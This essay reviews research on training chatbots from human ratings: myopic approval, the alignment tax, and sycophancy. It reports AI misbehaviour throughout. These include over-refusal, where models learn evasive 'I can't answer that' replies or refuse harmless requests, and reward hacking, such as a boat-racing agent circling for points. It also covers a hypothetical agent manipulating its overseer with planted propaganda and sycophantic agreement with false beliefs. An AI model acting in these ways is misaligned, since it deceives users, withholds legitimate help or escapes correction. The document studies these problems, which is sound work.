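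Knox and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading. The usual theory assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward collected within each clip. Suppose an agent loses one point per move and is shown in two clips of two moves each, walking towards its goal in one and away from it in the other. It loses two points in both, so the theory predicts no preference, but most people would choose the clip where the agent is getting closer.

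Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. For an action a in a situation s, let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a and then acts as well as possible, and let V\*(s) be the total if it acts as well as possible from the start. The optimal advantage is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The advantage is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. The agent walking towards its goal has an advantage of zero. The other agent ends up four moves worse off, two out and two back, so its advantage is −4.

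If ratings reflect advantage, myopic training can still take the future into account. Suppose a user asks a vague question. Guessing is worth 6 and ends the conversation, while asking for details is worth nothing in itself but leads to an answer worth 9. An agent that maximises its immediate reward guesses, but one that maximises its immediate advantage asks, because the advantage is −3 for guessing and 0 for asking.

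The argument holds in general. When the reward is the advantage, no action has a reward above zero, and in every situation at least one action has a reward of exactly zero. The best total an agent can still collect is therefore zero wherever it ends up, so later rewards can't change which action is best now, and the discount γ doesn't matter. Choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step is optimal over the whole task. An overseer who rated replies by their advantage would give almost exactly the far-sighted approval that MONA requires.

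When ratings are imperfect, using advantage myopically can be safer than maximising its sum over time. A learned advantage function will sometimes give a small positive value where the true one is zero. If those errors add up to a positive total around a loop of actions, an agent that maximises the sum of rewards can circle forever. An agent that considers only the current step has no such reason to keep circling, although it will still repeat any mistakes in the ratings.

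For chatbots, this is still an interpretation. Knox and colleagues say that the training code would be the same under both theories. Their experiments in this paper used artificial preferences in small grid worlds, although earlier work found that the advantage theory fits human choices better. Even if the theory describes well how people judge moves on a grid, that doesn't show they can foresee how an hour of programming will go.

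Shani and colleagues' teaching experiment suggests that raters struggle to judge a reply's long-term effects even when they try. One of their single-reply methods asked the rating model to judge each reply by its effect on the whole lesson, but this did worse than comparing complete lessons. A variant that played out both continuations before judging did no better than the first method. The researchers suspect that such estimates go out of date as training changes the teacher.

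Poor foresight mainly costs competence. The protection against multi-step hacking comes from the short horizon and from approval that doesn't depend on results, and ordinary single-turn ratings have both. (Some newer methods show raters the simulated consequences of an answer first, which gives up part of that protection.)

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted systems

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, as the case against myopic training. Ngo's first objection was that it makes the overseer's job harder. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognise a won game, whereas an overseer giving approval would have had to judge how good every move was. Similarly, if an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before giving any reward, but one using myopic training has to judge the email when the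 agent sends it.

Nor did he think this price buys a system that doesn't plan. For any approval function M(s, a), define the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A far-sighted agent values an action at R plus γ times the best value it can get next. If values equal M, the two γ terms cancel and leave M(s, a), so M is consistent as the far-sighted value of every action. The two agents therefore prefer exactly the same actions, though one trains on immediate approval and the other on a sum of future rewards. Planning ahead helps an agent as much under one scheme as under the other.

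Ngo also doubted that myopic training protects the overseer from manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph well, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda, which could then persuade the overseer to favour that paragraph. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thought it wouldn't be enough to train a competent agent.

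Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, conceded in reply that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, and said he had never counted myopic thinking as a main benefit. He valued approval training mainly because small mistakes in approval probably won't make a catastrophe the best option, whereas small mistakes in a reward can. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling.

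Shah agreed that Ngo's conversion of approval into reward was correct, but saw no reason to do it, because approval is already attached to the action that deserves the credit, and the agent would have to work that out again from the converted reward. Someone has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait a century to see them, and Shah would rather trust a person with that than the agent. The person could use AI help to stay more capable than the system being trained.

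Ngo and Shah came to agree that their dispute rested on whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. If they can't, the overseer Ngo describes will approve of gaining power whenever power helps with the task. Shah thought that people mostly judge by habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes.

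Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole task before approving each step. Ngo replied that this would bring back the reward for multi-step manipulation. MONA, a later paper that Shah co-wrote, rules out this kind of approval for that reason.

Both men's positions imply that a chatbot's ratings limit what training rewards but not what the model can think about. The base model learned to predict one word at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs, and its training text included a great deal about people who plan and deceive. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a trained-in "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. So if a chatbot schemed, that would not show that ratings had taught it to, and a chatbot that never schemes could still be capable of it.

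### What else shaped the chatbots

Ratings are one of several influences on a modern chatbot's behavior. The base model already has tendencies from its training text, and demonstrations add more. Gao and colleagues, for example, started every policy from a model trained on the InstructGPT demonstrations. Many developers also have a language model judge answers against written principles. This can still be myopic approval, but a model replaces the human overseer. Outcome-based training departs further from the idea because it rewards a sequence of steps for its result. Farquhar and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers were increasingly using multi-step reinforcement learning.

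A finished chatbot may flatter its users because of the ratings, or because it picked up the habit from people in its training text or from the demonstrations. If it handles a long task honestly, the cause may be outcome-based training or written principles rather than the ratings. Comparing chatbots from two companies hardly helps identify the cause, because the whole training process differs.

Comparing a model just before and after it trains on ratings isolates their effect much better. The earlier model should already be trained on demonstrations, because a comparison with the raw base model would mix in the effects of the demonstrations. Controlled experiments can also change one thing at a time, such as what raters can see or how strongly training optimizes for their ratings. Best-of-n sampling is especially convenient because it leaves the model unchanged and varies only how strictly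 the reward model selects among its answers.

By this standard, a well-documented older model such as InstructGPT is better evidence about ratings than the strongest chatbots of 2026. But it is a much weaker system, and its raters had an easier job.

| Myopic approval training | Training chatbots on ratings | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises each step separately | Optimises each reply separately, except in multi-turn versions | Close |
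| Keeps steps small enough to judge accurately | Accepts replies of any length | Good for short answers |
| Rewards an overseer's approval | Rewards a prediction of raters' choices | Good until the push becomes too strong |
| Asks the overseer to look ahead without seeing results | Hides results, but raters may judge only an impression | Partial |
| Can add an immediate reward from the environment | Normally uses ratings alone | Small mismatch |
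| Removes an incentive for multi-step hacks, not the ability to plan | Does the same across replies | Close |
| Is the training method under test | Is one stage among several | Poor for finished chatbots, better for before-and-after comparisons |

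## Whether assistants became more useful, and at what cost

The most detailed evidence on whether ratings make chatbots more useful dates from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each compared language models before and after training on ratings. Raters clearly preferred the trained models. Researchers still dispute whether the training made the models worse in other ways, and if so, how.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

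Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of the training data. In 85% of comparisons, their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size, 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the same GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times larger.

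When the researchers added a few examples of good behaviour to the start of GPT-3's prompt, the contractors' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that reduces the gap in reward from about 1.7 to 0.9. Roughly half of InstructGPT's lead therefore came from giving people, with no special effort on their part, what a skilled user could already get from GPT-3.

The researchers also tested a version that had only imitated demonstrations, to separate their effect from that of the ratings. It did better than the well-prompted GPT-3 but worse than the versions trained on comparisons, so the ratings helped too.

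Most of the people who judged the results had also made the choices used to train the model. To check whether the model had merely adapted to their tastes, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. That makes it unlikely that the model had fitted the quirks of the original 40 people, but both groups could have missed the same errors.

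The contractors also looked for particular faults. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied document, an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers to such tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is stronger evidence than a general preference, because the rater can check the answer against the prompt. (The comparison is again with GPT-3, so the demonstrations may deserve some of the credit.)

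Gains in truthfulness on open questions were smaller. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Human judges found that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, except at the smallest model size, where it did slightly worse. Two of the benchmark's creators had pointed out to InstructGPT's researchers that automatic scoring exaggerated the gains.

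When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for maximum bias, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. These results suggest that the model had mainly learned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed them even when this could cause harm.

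The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with written instructions. The resulting models did about as well on customers' prompts as a well-prompted GPT-3, and worse than the model trained to imitate demonstrations. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing, whereas academic collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification. A model can therefore improve for its customers while getting worse on benchmarks, which makes it harder to measure what a model loses through alignment.

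### Helpfulness and harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version of the method, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training treated as the one to avoid. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

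The researchers did not train the model to imitate human demonstrations. Before training on ratings, they used only "context distillation", which builds the effect of a standing prompt into the model and which they considered much like ordinary prompting. Their comparisons with raw language models therefore come closer than OpenAI's to isolating the effect of training on ratings.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness choices did worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. This makes sense, because a detailed answer is usually better when the question is honest but worse when the person asking is planning a burglary. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to predict both kinds of choices, and larger ones did so more accurately. Increasing the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%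 for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

The chatbots trained on this mixture were helpful and much harder to provoke than those trained on helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers preferred the best of them to professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned that this might not reflect performance on real tasks.

An earlier version had been too evasive. Replies like "I can't answer that" are easy to learn and score high on harmlessness, so the policy learned to refuse before it learned to be useful. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. This was hard to learn from their data because the crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the choices showed what to avoid but contained few examples of an excellent response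 to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

Fresh ratings also helped. Anthropic retrained its reward models and chatbots about once a week on comparisons of the newest models' replies. In a controlled test, the researchers trained one chatbot on about 44,000 of their original comparisons and another on the same number of comparisons, including some with replies from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. As a model improves, raters have to tell good answers from slightly better ones, and old comparisons contain few such pairs.

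Training on ratings also made the models' language more positive about every racial and religious group tested, but it did not remove bias. The large models' gender biases stayed very similar to those of the language models they started from.

### The same ratings, with less trustworthy results

Anthropic released much of its preference data, and other researchers used it to train their own models. For *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on this data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies in about 100,000 comparisons. They then trained one copy of each resulting model with PPO and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

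They tested five aspects of trustworthiness at each stage. The changes below are relative to the original models and averaged over all four models and both methods.

| Aspect | Measure | Change after training | Stage mostly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions that the model fails to call wrong | 31% better | Both |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements that the model agrees with | 150% worse | Imitation |
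| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | 25% worse | Imitation |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals information it has been asked to keep private | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations of a provocative sentence | Hardly any | Opposite effects |

The improvement in ethics may not reflect better moral judgement. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, and the researchers asked the model whether each action was against human morality, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. In the bias test, they asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, so a yes counted against it. If training simply made the models say yes more often, it would raise both the ethics score and the measured bias. Li and colleagues suggest that ratings for helpfulness made the models more sycophantic, but they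 use this to explain only the rise in bias, not the ethics result. A test that included innocent actions would show whether the models had become better at moral judgement.

The privacy result may have a similar cause. In each of 1,800 prompts, a user gives the model personal information, stresses that it is private, and then asks for it. The researchers think training for helpfulness made the models more likely to comply with the latest request without teaching them why the earlier request for privacy mattered. The test is also artificial, since the model reveals the information in the same conversation where the user shared it.

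Li and colleagues found that training on Anthropic's data made models less truthful, which seems to contradict Anthropic's own results. Bai and colleagues had found that training on ratings improved large models' TruthfulQA scores, and that the benefit grew with model size. But Li and colleagues used much smaller models, and the smallest InstructGPT had also become slightly less truthful. Most of the decline in their study came from training models to imitate the chosen replies, a step that Anthropic had skipped.

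Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy in these respects. But that research concerns how trustworthy models of different sizes are, not how training on ratings changes them. Anthropic's results are a good reason to doubt the extrapolation, at least on truthfulness.

### What general-purpose ratings can teach

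The toxicity result shows most clearly how training on comparisons differs from training on examples. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen replies as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen replies slightly increased toxicity, because the model learned to copy the toxic ones too. PPO and DPO then reduced it, because the rejected reply in a pair was usually the more toxic one.

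A model can learn from a comparison only through the differences between the two answers. If both answers respect a user's privacy, or neither does, the model learns nothing about privacy from the rater's choice. If the more helpful answer in many pairs is also the one that agrees with the user, training reinforces agreement along with helpfulness, because nothing in the data separates the two.

Two of InstructGPT's faults fit this account. It sometimes accepted false premises, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the small number of training prompts that contained them. It also gave several possible answers to simple questions with one fairly clear answer. The researchers had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that the contractors rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned this preference.

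Models can generalise well beyond what the raters saw. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, though both were very rare in its training data. Anthropic's crowdworkers weren't asked to test programming, and most probably couldn't have judged it. But when models already trained on Python code were then trained on the crowdworkers' ratings of conversations, the larger ones became better at writing programs. Bai and colleagues presume that these models had become better at following instructions in general.

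General-purpose ratings are good for teaching a model to do what people ask, because most pairs of responses test this. They are much less reliable for qualities that few pairs test or that conflict with giving the user what they want. Developers who care about privacy or stereotypes need pairs whose responses differ on those points, and raters who are told to look for the differences.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

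Even where ratings improve a model's behaviour, a company may refuse to use them if they make the model worse at something else or cost too much. Researchers call either drawback an alignment tax. Jan Leike distinguishes three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. If a model scores Z on some task before alignment training and a lower Z′ afterwards, it has paid a tax on that task. Leike prefers to measure the tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs when answering in order to get back to Z. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. (He gives 40% as the tax for needing the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks. By the same method it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.)

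A development tax is the work and money that go into alignment, including building the software, paying raters, buying computing time and employing researchers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5% to 20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3. Since InstructGPT's training used less than 2% of GPT-3's computing, people's time probably accounted for much of the expense. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the tax is proportionally smaller for larger models.

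A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a company can release a model. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike said OpenAI could later do it in about three by reusing data and code. He expected the delay to become a problem again once models took on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, because developers would need new ways to check answers.

The tax a company can bear depends on its competitors. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because its customers can easily switch. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users, although the products also differed in other ways. A much higher tax may be acceptable when a developer uses AI to do alignment research. If the research would cost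 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

### What the models forgot

InstructGPT did pay a performance tax. After training on ratings it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced the losses by mixing the original kind of training into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, this added a third term to the objective, after the expected reward and the KL penalty:

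c × average log-probability of ordinary text,

where c sets how much predicting ordinary text counts. This removed most of the losses and even put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. It still did worse on translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. Raters liked the answers about as much as before, so the remedy cost little in approval. It also worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

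That penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which may include very little translation, whereas ordinary text covers a much wider range.

Anthropic's results depended on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues tested their models on general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. Training on ratings lowered the average score of small models, a loss the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. Trivia was the only test on which the large models did not improve. Small models also got worse at programming, while large ones got better.

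On this basis Bai and colleagues claimed that alignment had "essentially no cost to performance" for large models. They suggested that larger models are less prone to forgetting, and warned that research on small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion. They also noted a possible complication, which is that their crowdworkers compared replies from models with 52 billion parameters, so the small models had to learn from judgements of text quite unlike their own.

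Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured forgetting throughout training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations with ChatGPT. They then used Anthropic's preference data, repeatedly having the model write several answers and training it on the one with the highest reward. They compared the model with itself just before this second stage, so the forgetting they measured can't be due to the earlier training on ChatGPT conversations.

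As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Depending on when training stopped, a developer could have reported either a gain or a loss in common-sense reasoning. A single before-and-after score can therefore be misleading about how much ability was lost in training, even for one model and one set of ratings.

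Lin and colleagues compared several remedies. Stopping early, limiting changes to the weights and adding a KL penalty all reduced forgetting, but also gave up some of the reward. The most efficient remedy was surprisingly simple. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training on ratings and θ for the weights afterwards, they used the average

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ,

with α between 0 and 1. For a given reward, the averaged model usually forgot less than models treated with other methods. It even did better than mixing in ordinary text on two of the three kinds of task. The researchers suspect that their sample of ordinary text was too small to preserve everything, since it covered only about 0.03% of the original training data.

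Averaging some layers more than others worked better still. When the researchers averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They think these layers represent basic features of language used in both translation and polite conversation. At least some of the drop in benchmark scores therefore comes from how developers change the weights, and developers can avoid that part without losing what the model learned from the ratings.

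### Can the tax be negative?

If alignment training improves performance, the alignment tax is negative. Leike thinks training on ratings had already made the tax negative for usability, since most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Benchmarks hardly capture this gain, because they don't measure how hard it is for a user to get a sensible answer. He adds that content restrictions may increase the tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

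In 2024 a group of alignment researchers argued that the field should look for methods with a negative tax, meaning safety methods that also make AI products better. They reasoned that companies are under enormous pressure to build more capable AI and will readily adopt such methods. Their main example was RLHF. It made models less toxic, and all the leading companies adopted it, probably because they couldn't have competed without it. GPT-4 was both more useful and better behaved than its base model. The researchers didn't claim that RLHF solved alignment, and they expected it to fail for much more capable systems.

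Critics objected that RLHF's gains may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness, since raters reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. If a company told its raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably lose no ability, and some users would welcome fewer refusals. In that case, training for harmlessness would still make the model less useful. Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict supports this objection.

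The researchers accepted that describing a whole technique as having a negative tax may be too simple. They replied that a method can improve both qualities compared with not using it, even if developers must then give up a little of one to gain a little of the other. Both sides can be right because they use different baselines. RLHF has a negative tax compared with a raw base model, which few customers want, and probably a positive one compared with a model trained only to be helpful.

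Published definitions differ on this point too. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as general performance before safety training minus performance afterwards, so the tax is negative when performance improves. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with models trained to reason at length, counts any improvement as zero tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes a result that experiments should test.

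Another objection is that ratings may bring out abilities the model already had without adding any. The 2022 results are good evidence for this. A few examples in the prompt closed about half of GPT-3's gap with InstructGPT. Training on ratings improved the benchmark scores of Anthropic's large models when the prompt contained no examples, but not when it contained some. If ratings had taught the models new facts or ways of reasoning, the improvement should have appeared in both cases.

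A hidden ability doesn't benefit a customer who can't find the right prompt for it. But a developer who compares an aligned model with a badly prompted base model will underestimate the base model and may miss a real loss of ability from alignment training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews the related hypothesis that later training changes a model's refusals and style of response more readily than its knowledge and reasoning. It finds evidence consistent with this in some models, but not enough to conclude that such training affects only style.

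The most serious objection concerns safety. Ratings discourage behaviour that people can recognise as bad, so a model may look well aligned while its less visible faults remain. Anyone who judges alignment by its behaviour will then be too optimistic and may stop looking for those faults. One critic argued that this made RLHF harmful on balance. It also makes AI more profitable, which speeds up its development, and developers could use it to train convincing spambots at least as easily as moderators that remove them.

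The defenders agreed that RLHF can hide problems and that a more useful AI isn't necessarily easier to make safe. But they thought it plainly false that current models would be better aligned without RLHF. Released models generally refuse to explain how to make anthrax or bombs, and the defenders gave much of the credit to RLHF and similar methods. Such refusals prevent some harm, whatever the model would do in other circumstances.

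The InstructGPT results support both sides to some extent. On tasks where raters could check the source, InstructGPT invented information half as often as GPT-3, so its answers were actually better as well as more appealing. But it was also more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be, so its low toxicity when told to be respectful was a poor guide to its behavior under other instructions.

### Measurements since 2025

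More recent measurements find large taxes in some models and almost none in others. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 on the study's own scale and tested two models. The results were as follows:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
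| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The study describes the overall loss of reasoning ability as slight, but Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics, a drop that an average over tests and models would hide. Truthfulness improved in both models, unlike in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so training on ratings doesn't always reduce truthfulness, even in models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

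Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave safety training to s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They trained it to imitate 1,000 refusals of harmful questions, in five passes, without anyone rating its answers. One set of refusals contained a short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal, and another, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long chains of thought. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science and the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

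| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more dangerous. Training it on short refusals almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left it less accurate than before it had learned to reason. Training it on long refusals removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7 points.

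Huang and colleagues' experiments don't quite support their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. The training data contained only refusals, so the model had no practice at solving problems while it learned to refuse. A thousand examples with the same short thought may also have taught it to stop thinking early, whatever the question. An obvious test would be to mix in ordinary problems, as OpenAI did with ordinary text.

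The results for other models also depended heavily on the training data. Training on SafeChain's long refusals lowered the score of a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, by only 1 point on GPQA, a test of advanced science, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text had come from another DeepSeek model, and the researchers suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what a model would write anyway. With a third model, LIMO, the same data reduced accuracy by 8 points and slightly increased harmful answers.

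Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work that freezes, during safety training, the parameters most important for reasoning, and other work that reports a better trade-off with shorter chains of thought. The second finding is hard to square with Huang and colleagues' results, in which the short thoughts did the most damage, so length is probably not the only thing that matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, by adding artificial text to the base model's training data, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

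Surveys of this work draw different conclusions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness* reports that a slight loss of ability remains even after the remedies it covers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a small amount of safety data can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with little loss of ability, while too much leads it to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* finds no basis for assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and recommends measuring safety, raters' preferences and performance together.

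Training on ratings therefore seems to reduce a model's abilities, but often only slightly, and developers can make the loss much smaller through their choice of data and training method. The large losses in reasoning models are weaker evidence about ratings, because they came from training the models to imitate refusals. Measuring the loss from ratings in a current reasoning model would require testing it just before and just after it is trained on them, with prompts good enough to bring out what it could already do.

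## Sycophancy: how ratings come to reward agreement

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or flatters a user who needs correction or qualification. The MONA paper says its method could not prevent sycophancy, because an agreeable reply wins approval immediately. Chatbots trained on ratings are sycophantic, and there is now a precise account of how ratings can make the problem worse, but it is harder to establish how much of it comes from the ratings.

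### Agreement, ignorance and sycophancy

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. A model that answers yes may be deferring to the user, or it may have learned the myth from its training text. To distinguish the two, researchers also ask the question without the user's opinion. If the model then answers no, the opinion changed its answer. If it answers yes both times, it may just have learned the myth.

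A model can be right to agree, so counting how often it agrees is not enough to measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. In one of its examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter fell ill. The user plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts. The model can appropriately sympathise with the user but should not endorse the fake reviews. A grader has to decide what response each claim deserves before judging the reply.

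Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition suited to mathematical analysis. For a prompt x that conveys a false belief and an answer y, let A(x, y) be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of giving an answer with A = 1 over a set of such prompts. They intend to exclude mistakes a model would make without any hint from the user, but the measure still counts agreement that comes from ignorance, so the comparison with a neutral question remains necessary.

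In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Greek and say it has long meant calculated insincerity for personal gain. A chatbot can be sycophantic without any such calculation, since training can make agreeable answers more likely just because they scored well. Batzner and colleagues found five main ways that researchers measure sycophancy, and complained that none of this work tests whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

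### The first measurements

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested models on questions in which users introduced themselves and stated a view, such as "Alice", a language researcher who gave her opinion on a dispute in her field. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. The amount of training on ratings made little difference, and the effect appeared even in models with no such training. A forum post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, disputes that last finding for OpenAI's models.

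These tests were multiple-choice, and the users stated their views in a rather artificial way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary requests. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude in four ways.

- They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
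- They answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They added a tentative wrong suggestion to a factual question. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, in Llama 2. GPT-4 resisted best.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

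A user's doubt is some evidence of a mistake, so an assistant isn't always wrong to change its answer in response. But the assistants also abandoned correct answers after saying they were highly confident in them. In the poetry test, the researchers used only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly, which rules out ignorance as the explanation.

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback. Their shared behaviour fits the idea that ratings cause sycophancy, but it can't show this without a comparison to models that weren't trained that way. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the ratings.

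### What raters and reward models preferred

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's published comparisons, known as HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which a weighted sum of these features replaces the gap in reward:

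P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weights α show what the raters favoured when the other listed features were equal. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it was not fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Raters favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they preferred, though not always the strongest. The effects were small. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, which would turn a 50–50 choice into 56–44.

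A second test compared replies that agree with a user's false belief to replies that correct it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

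The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement. People wrote the bare corrections, which gave no details, whereas each agreeing reply was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. A preference for detailed answers could account for much of the result. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it may partly reflect cases where Claude 2's reward model missed the error, because the "hardest" misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

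Crowdworkers also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They generally chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user in the conversation, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes therefore suggest that they were persuaded by a good argument for a false claim, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

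### When training increases agreement

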